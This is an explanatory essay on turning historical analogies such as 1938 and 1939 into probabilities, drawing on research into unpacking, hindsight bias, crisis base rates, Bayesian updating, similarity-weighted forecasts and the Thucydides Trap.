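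judged probability of H = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

In support theory, the judged probability of a description is the support for it divided by the total support for it and its alternative. Breaking a general description into named possibilities brings more evidence to mind and so usually raises its judged probability. In an invented example where the actual danger stays the same, a listener with one unit of support for "a catastrophe within ten years" and four units for "no catastrophe" would put the chance at 1/5, or 20 percent. If the speaker's examples doubled the support for a catastrophe, the answer would rise to 2/6, or 33 percent. If a sceptic instead doubled the support for no catastrophe, by listing ways governments might calm a crisis, the answer would fall to 1/9, or 11 percent.

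*Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) reports the same tendency in doctors. The researchers gave 59 hospital physicians a description of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them assigned probabilities to two diagnoses and to "none of the above", which received 50 percent on average. The other half saw three more diagnoses by name. These three and "none of the above" together received 69 percent, although they covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" alone did for the first group.

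Another 52 physicians read about a man who had suffered a heart attack, and each estimated the chance of one of four outcomes, from death in hospital to surviving more than ten years. The four average estimates added up to 164 percent instead of 100. A person who estimates the chances of five catastrophes separately and then combines them could easily overestimate the total risk in the same way.

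The wording of an insurance policy can have a similar effect. Johnson, Hershey and colleagues found in *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions* (1993) that people made hypothetical insurance choices that broke basic laws of probability. The psychologist Craig Fox describes one of their results in *The Impact of Extreme Events in Decisions Under Uncertainty*, a note written after the attacks of September 11, 2001. People said they would pay more for a policy covering hospitalization for "any disease or accident" than for one covering it "for any reason", even though the second covers everything the first does.

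### Why a list of examples can backfire

Naming specific dangers makes a comparison less vague, but it can also make a catastrophe seem less likely. *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* (Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski, 2001) compared the effects of typical and untypical examples in a study of 162 students. One question described Sarah, a cheerful eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students judged how likely she was to hate some types of pets. Others judged how likely she was to hate "tarantulas or some other types of pets", or "horses or some other types of pets". Across the questions, the average estimate was 56.2 percent with no example, 57.3 percent with a typical one, such as tarantulas, and 44.6 percent with an untypical one, such as horses.

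The researchers' explanation is that people understand a general category through its typical members. Naming an odd member makes them include a weak case they would otherwise have ignored, and they seem to average its plausibility with the rest instead of adding it. Merely reminding students of the odd example beforehand, in a list of words to memorize, made no difference. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues report the same pattern in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*. Naming typical examples had no effect, while naming untypical ones lowered the probability people assigned.

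Unpacking is less dependable than support theory suggests, and there were early hints of this. According to the abstract of *Fault Trees*, the 1978 paper on the car diagrams, adding detail had only small effects on people's judgments. In *Unpacking Unpacking*, Redden and Frederick (2011) ran six studies in which extra detail often made an event seem less likely. They attribute this to people treating the effort of understanding a complicated description as a sign that the event is improbable. The drop was largest when people would easily have thought of the details anyway.

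Someone who fears an unprecedented disaster has difficulty finding a useful historical comparison. Familiar examples may add nothing, because listeners have already thought of them, and unfamiliar ones are atypical almost by definition.

Giving the probability of each route may not help either. In *The Unlikelihood Effect*, Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) told participants that everyone had a 58 percent chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. Some then read the names of seven kinds of flea that carried it. Others also read the chance of catching it from each kind, such as 8 percent, with the seven figures adding up to 58. Across a series of experiments on this and other risks, people thought an outcome less likely when they had seen the small probability of each route, even if they had also seen the total. Some participants may have misread the figures, perhaps taking 8 percent to mean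 8 percent of the 58. But a speaker who lists five routes at 4 percent each risks being misread in the same way, and may leave the audience less worried than one who gives only the total, 18.5 percent.

A single detailed story has the opposite problem, because added details can make it more believable even as they make it less likely. In July 1982, 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, estimated the chances of various events in the following year. One group's average estimate for a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union was 0.14 percent. The other group's average for a Russian invasion of Poland together with a suspension of relations was 0.47 percent. The combination can't be more likely than the suspension alone, because it includes the suspension. Judging a combination of events more likely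 than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy. Here the invasion supplied a reason for the break in relations, which made the whole story easier to believe.

A speaker could therefore make a catastrophe seem more likely by describing one of the five routes well. The audience would then worry about a route that the speaker thinks has only a 4 percent chance of happening, and might prepare only for that one.

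### What a listener takes from 1939

A speaker who compares the present with 1939 can convey danger without listing possible catastrophes or inventing a story about one. The audience has no predicted chain of events to pick apart, because everything in the story has already happened, and they know how it ended. The comparison links the speaker's vague "something else" to bombed cities and tens of millions of dead. Fox thinks such images matter a great deal, because it is "almost impossible to fear that which we cannot imagine".

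According to Fox, before people act against a danger, they have to notice it, judge how likely it is, and decide how much weight to give that likelihood. A vivid comparison might affect any of these steps. In one experiment he describes, participants found an electric shock about as unattractive as losing $20, but they would pay seven times as much to avoid a 1 percent chance of the shock as to avoid the same chance of losing the money. Both groups knew that the chance was 1 percent, so the difference came from the weight they gave it. Someone who hears a comparison with 1939 might likewise become more willing to pay for bomb shelters without thinking war any more likely than before. This would fit the weak effects on prediction that Ghilani and colleagues found, although they did not test this possibility.

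A comparison to 1939 is a poor way to convey an unknown danger because it brings to mind a specific one, a war that actually happened. If a speaker uses it to mean "about one chance in five," the audience may think the speaker considers disaster almost certain.

The difference matters for accuracy. Suppose that the true chance of a catastrophe is 18.5 percent, and compare what three listeners can expect on the Brier score, where lower is better. One who believes 18.5 percent would average about 0.15. One who dismisses every story, and so believes 0 percent, would average 0.185. One who takes 1939 to mean 90 percent would average 0.66. On this measure, the listener whom the speaker alarmed ends up far worse informed than the one who ignored the warning. (The score takes no account of stakes. If precautions are cheap and the disaster is enormous, the alarmed listener may still make the better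 decisions.)

The listener may also expect the new danger to take the same form as the old one. The Second World War had an aggressor with territorial demands, armies that crossed borders, and a start date. Someone who expects the next catastrophe to look like that will watch for troop movements, and may miss an epidemic or a collapse of the electricity supply. Remembered disasters can also limit the scale of what people expect. In a 1962 study of people living on flood plains, quoted by Slovic and colleagues, the geographer Robert Kates found that recent floods seemed to set an upper bound on the losses that managers thought worth worrying about. He described the residents as "prisoners of their experience". Most people alive today know the Second World War only from films and family stories, but it may set a similar bound.

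Most listeners also lack the detailed knowledge that would let them adjust the picture a comparison gives them. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?*, a commentary on the limits of policymaking by analogy, observes that few people who refer to the Munich Agreement know it in fine detail. They are much more likely to know that war followed than how uncertain that looked beforehand.

### Three speakers since 2022

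European politicians and soldiers have made many such comparisons since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. These comparisons are rarely as vague as the dread described above, because Russia is an obvious source of danger, but the speakers usually don't specify what would happen, to whom, or how likely it is.

In June 2022 General Sir Patrick Sanders, the new head of the British Army, told a conference in London that this was "our 1937 moment". Britain was not at war, he said, but it had to act quickly to avoid being drawn into one by a failure to contain Russian expansion. His warning was conditional and gave no probability or date, but the choice of year suggests a timetable. Britain was about two years from war in 1937, so a listener who took the comparison literally would have expected war by the summer of 2024 or soon after.

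Grant Shapps, then the British defence secretary, said in January 2024 that the world was moving "from a post-war to pre-war world". He added that within five years Britain could be looking at several theatres of conflict involving Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. He named a period and the adversaries, but "could" fits both a 2 percent chance and a 70 percent chance, so he would not be wrong if no such conflict had come by 2029.

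Donald Tusk, the Polish prime minister, came closest to using 1939 only to convey a sense of danger. In an interview published by several European newspapers in March 2024, he said that Europe had entered a "pre-war era". He recalled a photograph of cheerful people on the beach at Sopot, near his native Gdańsk, on August 31, 1939, the day before the war began a few kilometres away. He also said that any scenario was possible, which left open what form the danger would take. He warned that nobody in Europe could feel safe if Ukraine lost, but he gave no probability that Ukraine would lose or that a wider war would follow.

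Tusk was more precise in September 2025, after Russian drones had entered Polish airspace. He told parliament that Poland was the closest it had been to open conflict since the Second World War, but that he had no reason to believe it was on the brink of war. The second remark is valuable because it rules something out, and a listener who had taken the photograph of Sopot to mean that war was nearly certain would have had to reconsider.

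### Persuasion without accuracy

The best evidence that historical comparisons persuade the public comes from *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024). In its three preregistered experiments, 4,444 Americans read about imaginary crises, most set in 2030. In one, China invaded Taiwan and the president proposed a strong military response. Some participants also read that the president had justified the response by comparing the situation with Munich. Other crises came with comparisons to the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Bosnian War, the Vietnam War and the Philippine–American War.

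Across the three experiments, a comparison raised the share of people who thought the president had chosen the best strategy by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The comparisons with Vietnam and the Philippines had no statistically significant effect, probably because they were arguments against a policy the president had rejected and gave little support to the one he had chosen.

In these averages, the share of participants who expected the policy to succeed also rose, by 7.8 percentage points. But the largest change Blair and colleagues report was in the share who viewed the president's personal qualities favorably, such as competence and knowledge of history, which rose by 14.2 points. People may trust a forecast more because the person making it seems well read.

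In those comparisons, the other participants had read no justification. The third experiment was a harder test because it compared the Munich analogy with two other reasons for the same response to the invasion of Taiwan. The president said either that he had a gut feeling that China had expansionist aims, or that experts from the State and Defense Departments had reached that conclusion. The analogy did better than the gut feeling (p = .034), but there was no detectable difference between the analogy and the experts' conclusion (p = .413). The version published in August 2026, *Historical Analogies and Public Support for Foreign Policy Action*, keeps these conclusions and adds that the other justifications work in similar ways.

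The Strategist's commentary appears to be describing this study when it mentions one in which historical comparisons raised support for a policy by about 7 percent. Participants answered a narrower question, which was whether the president had chosen well. The crises were imaginary, so nobody can say whether the comparison improved their judgment. Americans who read about Munich would have become more confident in the president whether or not a real Chinese government intended further conquests.

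*The Effect of Historical Analogies on Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2025) tested excerpts from speeches in which the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, referred to each audience's own past, such as Pearl Harbor for Americans and the Holocaust for Germans and Israelis. The excerpts stirred distinctive emotions in all four countries studied, but they increased support for aiding Ukraine only in Israel, where people thought their government was doing too little. A comparison can therefore convey a mood without changing most people's opinions.

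### Whether such a warning is honest, and how to score it

A defender of the 1939 comparison can say that it is more honest than the alternatives, because its vagueness accurately reflects how little the speaker knows about what will happen. On this view, a detailed scenario would be more convincing than it deserved to be, and a list of routes to catastrophe would leave some out, which the audience would then forget about.

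This is a fair defence of leaving out the form of the catastrophe, but a much weaker one of leaving out everything else. If any disaster at any time would count, the warning can never turn out false. After a war, a pandemic or a financial crash, the speaker can claim to have felt it coming, and hindsight bias will make the audience more likely to agree. If nothing happens, the speaker can say that it is still 1938 and the disaster is yet to come.

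A specific forecast can still be wrong. Fox recounts how Iben Browning, a climatologist who sold long-range weather forecasts, predicted an earthquake on the New Madrid fault in the central United States on or around December 3, 1990. Earthquake experts rejected the forecast, but people in the region bought insurance and many planned to leave. No major earthquake came. Browning's warning had a weaker basis than most comparisons with 1939, but it had the advantage that everybody could see by the middle of December that it had failed.

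A forecaster can make a checkable prediction without naming a cause. Insurers do something similar when they cover hospitalization for any reason. They don't know what will put a customer in hospital, but they have to decide what counts as hospitalization, how long the cover lasts and what to charge. A speaker who fears an unknown catastrophe could likewise say, "I think there is an 18 percent chance that, by the end of 2031, an event of any kind will kill at least ten million people within a year." They would also need to say whose death count will settle the matter, and whether a war and the famine it causes are one event or two.

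Several such statements would show more of what the speaker believes. The figures below are invented, and give the chance of at least one such event from the start of 2027:

| Deaths within a year | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 million | 7% | 30% |
| At least 10 million | 4% | 18% |
| At least 100 million | 1% | 5% |

Each row is based on a roughly constant danger from year to year. A speaker who compares the present to August 1939, when war was only days away, should put much more of the probability in the first column, while one who means 1937 should put more of it later. The rows also show whether the speaker fears something on the scale of a world war or something smaller. The speaker can convey all of this without mentioning Russia, viruses or computers.

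Asking about a threshold may also avoid some of the distortions that come from lists. Redelmeier and colleagues asked one group of medical students for the chance that the heart attack patient would survive his hospital stay, and another group for the chance that he would die. The average answers were 78 and 21 percent, which add up to 99 percent, almost exactly what they should. But Fox warns that considering only two possibilities can pull people's estimates toward 50 percent, so an estimate can be much too high even when the two answers are consistent.

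Scoring the table would take time. If the speaker says 18 percent, the Brier score is 0.67 if the catastrophe happens and 0.03 if it doesn't. As with May's prediction about the Cold War, one result would be weak evidence of the speaker's judgment. A fair test would include forecasts from people who see no resemblance to 1939. It would also help to know what the speaker would have said in a year that felt ordinary, because if the answer is again 18 percent, the feeling of 1939 has added nothing to the forecast.

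## How a resemblance can be turned into a probability

People remember the Munich agreement of 1938 because war followed. If Hitler had stopped at the Sudetenland, only specialists might know about it now, and politicians would not compare the present with it. Most people have forgotten the crises that ended quietly, so when they try to recall a situation like today's, the ones they remember are largely disasters. Researchers call this selecting on the outcome. Someone who consults only crises that led to war will find that war always followed, whatever the present looks like.

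To get a probability, a forecaster has to add back the cases that did not end in catastrophe and judge the warning signs in every case by the same standard. Judging them consistently is difficult because the forecaster already knows how each crisis ended.

### What knowing the ending does to judgment

Fischhoff measured the effect of knowing an event's outcome in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a 1975 paper that a medical journal reprinted in 2003. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as the British campaign of 1814 against the Gurkhas of Nepal. The passage described advantages on both sides. The Gurkhas numbered only about 12,000, but they were brave and suited to fighting in the mountains, while the older British commanders had learned to fight on the plains.

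In Fischhoff's experiment, one group read a passage and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Four other groups read the same passage with an extra sentence saying which outcome had occurred, and then estimated how likely each outcome had been. Fischhoff gave each of these four groups a different outcome, so three of them received false information.

| Outcome | Estimate by students who did not know the ending | Estimate by students who read that this was the ending |
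|---|---|---|
| British victory (what happened) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate, peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, using four events, which gave 24 comparisons like those in the table. The reported outcome seemed more likely in all 24, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Reporting an outcome roughly doubled its apparent odds, and the effect was largest for outcomes that had seemed improbable.

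Some of this could be sensible, since the Gurkhas' victory is evidence about the Gurkhas. So Fischhoff gave 80 more students an ending and asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known it. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points too high on average. In a third experiment, students who knew an ending guessed the estimates of students who didn't, and their guesses were too high by a similar amount.

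Hindsight also changed which facts seemed important. Students rated the relevance of facts on a seven-point scale. Those who read that the British had won gave an average of 5.78 to the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses", which could help explain the victory. The average was 4.11 among students who read that the Gurkhas had won and 4.28 among those who read no ending.

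The groups were small, often about 20 students, and people know far more about 1938 than these students knew about Nepal. But the same thing probably happens when someone searches the events of 1938 for warning signs. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied the American failure to foresee Pearl Harbor and wrote that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear". Someone who overrates the signs of 1938 will then overrate them when they appear today.

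### How often crises end in war

The International Crisis Behavior project records international crises since the end of the First World War, including many that few people remember. It counts a case as a crisis when leaders perceive a serious threat, have limited time to respond and see a real possibility of military hostilities. In *Revenge of the Experts* (August 2026), the political scientist Adi Rao uses the project's data to give base rates for crises since 1945. Of these, 17 percent reached full-scale war, roughly a quarter stopped at serious clashes, roughly a third stopped at minor ones, and the remaining quarter or so involved no violence.

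The rate of escalation depended on how the crisis began and how much leaders thought was at stake:

| Type of crisis since 1945 | Share that reached serious clashes or full-scale war |
|---|---|
| Opened with violence | 61% |
| Opened with verbal, political or economic acts | 23% |
| Opened with nonviolent military moves, such as mobilisation | 19% |
| Leaders saw an existential threat | 69% |
| Leaders saw a lesser threat | 37% |

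These percentages include serious clashes that stopped short of war, so the 69 percent is not the chance of war. The figure for military moves is perhaps the most surprising. Crises that opened with mobilisations or shows of force escalated about as often as those that opened with words or sanctions, and much less often than those that opened with violence, even though troops massing on a border readily remind people of the 1930s.

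Many academic models of conflict start from a different reference class, every pair of countries in the world. There are nearly 19,000 such pairs, and almost none go to war in any given year. Rao points out that nobody expects Indonesia to invade Bolivia. These two countries have no active dispute and no troops facing each other, so we can learn very little from their peaceful record about two countries that do. A forecaster who begins with all pairs will start with a probability of war so close to zero that almost any warning seems alarmist.

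The opposite mistake is to start from 17 percent when there is no crisis. A year of general unease about the state of the world, without an ultimatum or a deadline, doesn't meet the project's conditions for including a case. Rao notes that the records also leave out hostile speeches and border incidents that never became crises. The 17 percent is therefore a good starting point for a government facing a crisis this week, but probably much too high for a columnist worried about a particular dispute.

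### What a resemblance adds

Suppose a crisis has begun, and it resembles 1938. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, says how far this should move the forecaster:

odds of war after noticing the resemblance = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as often such a resemblance appears when a war follows as when none does. A 17 percent chance means odds of 0.17/0.83, or about 0.205. If the ratio is 2, the odds double to 0.41, which is a probability of 0.41/1.41, or 29 percent.

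It may be easier to picture 100 crises, of which 17 become wars and 83 do not. Nobody has counted how many crises of each kind resembled 1938, so the shares below are invented.

| Share of the 17 wars preceded by a resemblance to 1938 | Share of the other 83 crises that had the resemblance | Likelihood ratio | Chance of war, given the resemblance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 20% |
| 60% | 30% | 2 | 29% |
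| 60% | 12% | 5 | 51% |

The wars resemble 1938 equally in every row, so the probability ranges from 20 to 51 percent only because the crises that did not lead to war differ between rows.

An argument about whether "this is like 1938" is an argument about the likelihood ratio, although the people having it may not realise this. They may agree on every similarity and still disagree about the chance of war, because one thinks most crises have an angry dictator and a disputed province and the other thinks few do. Another parallel doesn't change the forecast if it is just as common in crises that pass as in crises that lead to war. The same is true of the differences a sceptic might list. A difference in the leaders' appearance is irrelevant, but it might matter a great deal if today's leader has no plan for further conquests.

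Rao's figures allow a rough check on how large such ratios tend to be. About 42 percent of all the crises reached serious clashes or war. Among those in which leaders saw an existential threat, the share was 69 percent, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 3. The ratio for a violent opening is about 2. For an opening with nonviolent military moves it is about 0.3, and since a ratio below 1 lowers the probability, a forecaster who knew only how the crisis had opened should find this slightly reassuring. (These ratios apply to serious clashes and war together, and might be different for war alone.)

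If a listener hears "1939" and concludes that war is 90 percent likely, getting there from 17 percent requires a ratio of about 44. An existential threat, one of the more alarming things a crisis can involve, gives a ratio of about 3. Even that may be a little too high if knowing what came next influenced the researchers who judged how grave each threat had seemed. A general likeness to 1938 is very unlikely to be fifteen times as informative as an existential threat.

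The ratios for several signs can be multiplied only if the signs are separate pieces of evidence, meaning that among crises with the same outcome, having one sign makes the others no more common. Three such signs with a ratio of 2 each would give 8, and raise the chance of war from 17 to 62 percent. But a territorial demand, an ultimatum and a speech about oppressed compatriots usually occur together. If they always did, the correct ratio for all three would be 2, the same as for one, and the chance of war would rise only to 29 percent.

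Hindsight makes the signs before past wars look stronger than they were, and people forget quiet times when the same signs appeared. Both errors inflate estimates of how much more often the signs appear before wars than in quiet times, so a forecaster who has to guess this ratio should probably guess low.

### Weighing several cases at once

The calculation above treats resemblance as something a crisis either has or lacks, when in practice one past case is a close match and another a loose one. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler developed an approach that takes account of this. It gives each past case a similarity score and then takes a weighted average of what happened:

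P = sum of (similarity × outcome) / sum of similarities

The outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. If every case is equally similar, the formula gives the ordinary base rate. If identical cases have a similarity of 1 and all others have 0, it gives the base rate among the identical cases. *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies* (Billot, Gilboa and colleagues, 2005) describes the formula as covering the whole range between these extremes, for use when there are many past cases but few exact matches.

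Here is an example with invented scores, in which the cases other than 1938 are stand-ins:

| Past case | Similarity to the present | War followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Crisis B | 0.6 | 0 |
| Crisis C | 0.6 | 0 |
| Crisis D | 0.5 | 1 |
| Crisis E | 0.4 | 0 |

With all five cases, the formula gives (0.9 + 0.5)/3.0, or 47 percent. A forecaster who considers only 1938 gets 0.9/0.9, or 100 percent. The similarity score makes no difference when there is only one case, since a score of 0.1 would also give 100 percent. Billot and colleagues call this result "quite extreme" and intend the formula for large collections of cases.

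The answer also depends on which cases are on the list and how the forecaster codes them. A forecaster who forgot crises B and C would get 1.4/1.8, or 78 percent. The Munich crisis of 1938 is hard to code because it ended in a settlement, and the war began eleven months later in a dispute over Poland. If the question is whether a crisis leads to war within six months, 1938 counts as a 0, and the answer falls to 17 percent.

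Similarity scores chosen by hand can easily reflect the forecaster's hopes or fears. Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler (2009), in *On the definition of objective probabilities by empirical similarity*, propose estimating them from the data instead. Their main example is Mary, a patient who wants to know the chance that an operation will succeed. A computer predicts each past patient's result from the results of all the others, and chooses the weights on features such as age and blood pressure that minimize the squared errors. Those weights then determine how similar each past patient is to Mary.

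The formula rests on a principle about combining evidence. If two doctors with separate records both conclude that an operation will probably succeed, pooling their records should not reverse that conclusion. Billot and colleagues proved that, when a forecast has at least three possible outcomes, anyone who follows a slightly stronger version of this principle and ignores the order of the cases is in effect taking a weighted average, with some exceptions.

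Gilboa and colleagues also consider George, an investor who wants to know the chance of another war in the Middle East within a year, and they conclude that their method does not work for him. George has the usual trouble deciding how to count past cases, since some wars last several years and his records could start in 1945 or in biblical times. More importantly, past wars affect later ones, because governments learn lessons and acquire grievances from them. Mary, by contrast, can reasonably assume that another patient's operation doesn't affect hers.

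The Munich analogy illustrates this problem. Truman sent troops to Korea in 1950 partly because of the lessons he drew from the 1930s, so Korea is not an independent test of what happens when one country invades another. Because people keep citing 1938, later cases are partly reactions to it. Gilboa and colleagues know of no method that would give George a probability most reasonable people would accept. The 47 percent in the example is therefore best understood as a summary of one forecaster's judgments about five cases. It improves on "this feels like 1938" because someone who disagrees can point to the case or score they would change.

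### Tests in business

The best tests of such methods come from investment and film. In *Robust analogizing and the outside view* (2012), Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer report a study of private-equity decisions in which forming a reference class of analogies worked better than relying on a few that the decision maker knew well. They also found that similarity-weighted forecasts of film revenues were more accurate than forecasts from regression, the usual statistical method, which fits a formula to measurable features.

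*Deciding How to Decide*, by Hugh Courtney, Lovallo and Clarke, describes how the film forecasts worked. For each of 19 new films, ordinary moviegoers read a short summary of the plot, stars and other features, then rated how similar the film was to ones already released. The researchers forecast each new film's revenue by averaging the older films' revenues, giving more weight to the more similar ones. These forecasts were on average twice as accurate as those based on expert opinion and standard regression, and were especially good at identifying films that would earn little.

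People with no expertise supplied the ratings. They only had to say how alike two films were, not predict anything. Film executives, by contrast, seem to use very few comparisons. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* reports that the head of a major studio typically used one past film to forecast revenue, and had never used more than two.

McKinsey Quarterly also describes an exercise at a private-equity company, where a group built a forecast for an investment step by step and expected a return of about 50 percent. They then compared it with other investments, and their forecast was more than double the return on the most similar ones. The comparison gave them a good reason to doubt their forecast, but the investment was still running, so the exercise doesn't show which figure was closer to the actual return.

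Nineteen films is a small test, and films are much easier to forecast this way than wars. Studios release many similar films every year, their earnings are soon public, and one film's revenue has little effect on the next film's. But collecting cases can be quick even for armed conflict. In 2004 Kalev Sepp, a former US special forces officer, compiled a list of 53 past counterinsurgency campaigns to compare with the war in Iraq. According to McKinsey Quarterly, he did it alone in little more than 36 hours.

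### Sixteen rivalries and one percentage

The best-known attempt to replace a single analogy with a count of cases is the "Thucydides Trap" of Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard. Thucydides, the ancient Greek historian, blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on Athens's growth and the fear it caused in Sparta. Allison asked how often war had followed when a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* (2015) lists 16 such rivalries since the late fifteenth century, 12 of which ended in war. If the United States and China are the seventeenth case, the obvious estimate of the chance of war is 12/16, or 75 percent.

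Allison's method improves on saying that the present is like 1914, because his team published a rule for choosing cases, included the ones that ended peacefully, and defined war as a military conflict that kills at least 1,000 people a year. But the team still had to decide what counted as a case. The Ottoman Empire's rivalry with the Hapsburgs, who dominated central Europe, is one case, although it includes wars fought between 1526 and 1699. The Second World War is split into two, for Germany's challenge in Europe and Japan's challenge to the United States.

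The cases also affected one another, as Gilboa and colleagues would expect. The second case on the list, France's war with the Hapsburgs, contributed to the third, the Ottoman wars. According to the Case File, the French king sought an alliance with the Ottoman sultan after the Hapsburgs defeated him.

Students and faculty at New York University repeated the exercise with the same definitions and historical literature, and found 21 cases instead of 16. They then dropped three that they considered mainly dynastic or religious, and so irrelevant to China, which left 18. They also found that war was common overall but absent in the most recent period. The same is true of Allison's list, where neither of the two rivalries since 1945 (the Soviet Union's with the United States, and reunified Germany's with Britain and France) led to war. A forecaster can therefore get 75 percent or 0 percent from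 Allison's list, depending on whether the sixteenth century seems relevant to two countries with nuclear weapons.

Hanania (2021), in *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth*, argues that unclear definitions, omitted variables and selection bias each make the findings useless for prediction. The complaint about definitions is hard to answer, and the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* concedes much of it, acknowledging that national power has no agreed measure. The team relied on leading historians' accounts of which power was rising and which was ruling. Omitted variables are other causes, such as a religious quarrel or a disputed throne, that may have produced a war whether or not one side was rising. *Why Thucydides' Trap Misinforms Sino-American Relations* adds that the mechanism by which a shift in power supposedly causes war is poorly specified.

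On selection bias, the Belfer Center replies that the team tried to include every case since 1500, and that a complete list can't be a biased sample. But historians are probably more likely to notice a rising power that went to war. A war draws attention to the rivalry that came before it, while a country that overtakes another without much trouble may never appear in the histories as a threat. If the list is missing four such peaceful cases, the rate of war falls from 75 to 60 percent.

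The Belfer Center also reports that only six of the 95 wars between states since 1816 fit the pattern. That is the share of wars that involved such a rivalry, but forecasting how dangerous a rising power is requires the share of such rivalries that led to war.

Even a perfect list of 16 cases would be too short to give a precise probability. If the cases were independent and the danger had been the same throughout, 12 wars would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 50 to 90 percent. In *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, Hanania notes that an appendix to Allison's book, titled "Seven Straw Men", discusses the objection that there are too few cases.

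Allison's broader defence is that the book is meant "not to predict the future but to prevent it", in the words of the Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap* page, and that the four peaceful cases show how statesmen avoided war. That is a reasonable use of history whether the rate is 75 or 50 percent. But 12 out of 16 is the part people remember, and it is easy to take as a forecast.

### When there are few precedents or none

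Political scientists find escalation hard to predict even with hundreds of crises to study, and many of the disasters people fear most have far fewer precedents. *Tipping Points* (Chen, Ripsman and colleagues, 2022) lists the shortage of cases and of good data among the main barriers to quantitative analysis of how crises escalate.

Nuclear war is the clearest example. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) notes that countries have used nuclear weapons in only one conflict, the Second World War, and that this case is a doubtful guide to the present. Japan did not know the weapons existed, so the United States could not have forced a surrender by threatening to use them. Nuclear use has been even remotely plausible in only a handful of crises since then, so forecasters lack the data they normally use to calibrate their judgment.

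The similarity formula gives a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states a probability of exactly zero, which nobody should believe, because every past outcome is a 0. Eighty years without nuclear use is some evidence of safety, but less than it may seem. Suppose the chance of an attack is the same every year. If it were 3.7 percent, the chance of eighty years without an attack would still be about 5 percent, so the record doesn't firmly rule out an annual chance that high. Over a decade, it amounts to a 31 percent chance.

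Averages of past cases also can't extend a trend beyond the range of those cases. Gilboa and colleagues give the example of an event that occurs 10 percent of the time when some factor is at level 1, 20 percent at level 2, 30 percent at level 3 and 40 percent at level 4. Most people would guess 50 percent for level 5, but the formula can never give more than 40. Similarly, an average of past death tolls can't be higher than the worst of them. If a danger is growing, or takes a form that no past disaster took, the method will miss what is new about it.

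Forecasters can get more cases by choosing a broader reference class, such as all new weapons or all new technologies, but those cases may have little in common with the event in question. *The Outside View's Domain*, a forum post, mocks this habit with an imaginary dialogue in which Plato argues that life must come from death because waking comes from sleep. When his companion objects that these are different things, Plato accuses him of ignoring research on the outside view, the practice of forecasting from similar cases instead of the details of the case at hand. The joke doesn't settle how to tell when cases are similar enough, and people who disagree about AI have much the same argument over which past events to compare it with.

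Another response is to guess and say openly how uncertain the guess is. *Great power war*, an article from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a best guess of between 0.05 and 2 percent, a fortyfold range, for the chance that war directly causes an existential catastrophe in the next century, meaning human extinction or lasting damage to humanity's prospects.

A forecaster can sometimes do a little better by splitting the event into steps, some of which have precedents. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of a serious crisis between two nuclear-armed states in the next decade, and a 17 percent chance that such a crisis becomes a full-scale war. The 17 percent comes from crises of all kinds, so it may not apply to countries that can destroy each other. If the chance of nuclear use in such a war is between 1 and 50 percent, the chance of the whole sequence is between 0.085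 and 4.25 percent. Past crises help estimate the second step, but the fifty-fold range comes entirely from the third, which has no precedents.

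## How warnings that cite 1938 have turned out

Politicians have used the Munich comparison long enough for it to have a track record. *Not Everything Is Munich and Hitler*, in The National Interest, reports that American officials were citing the lessons of Munich as early as the summer of 1945. Record (2008) writes in *Retiring Hitler and “Appeasement” from the National Security Debate* that every president since then except Jimmy Carter had routinely invoked Munich. These speakers were arguing for a policy, but their argument depends on the forecast that an adversary who gets away with one aggression will go on to a larger one.

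| Warning | Expected without resistance | Response | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950: Harry Truman | More communist attacks, then a world war | The United States and its allies fought | Armistice near the old border in 1953, after millions of deaths |
| Suez, 1956: Anthony Eden | Egypt would bring down Arab governments and control Europe's oil | Britain and France attacked, then withdrew | Egypt kept the canal; two of the four governments Eden named fell or merged with Egypt |
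| Cuba, 1962: General Curtis LeMay | War, and more Soviet pressure on Berlin | A blockade, then a bargain | The missiles left Cuba; no new Berlin crisis |
| Vietnam, 1965: Lyndon Johnson | War in one country after another | The United States fought until 1973 | Communists won in Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia in 1975 |
| Kuwait, 1990: George H. W. Bush | More Iraqi aggression in the Gulf | A coalition drove Iraq out | Iraq invaded no other country |
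| Iraq, 2002–03: George W. Bush and his advisers | A growing arsenal and a worse war later | The United States and its allies invaded | They found no such arsenal; years of war |
| Iran, from 2006: Benjamin Netanyahu | A nuclear-armed Iran attempting another Holocaust | Sanctions, sabotage, a deal in 2015, airstrikes in 2025, war in 2026 | Iran had no bomb when the 2025 strikes began |
| Crimea, 2014: Hillary Clinton and others | Russia would take more of Ukraine | Sanctions and limited military aid | War in eastern Ukraine, then a full invasion in 2022 |

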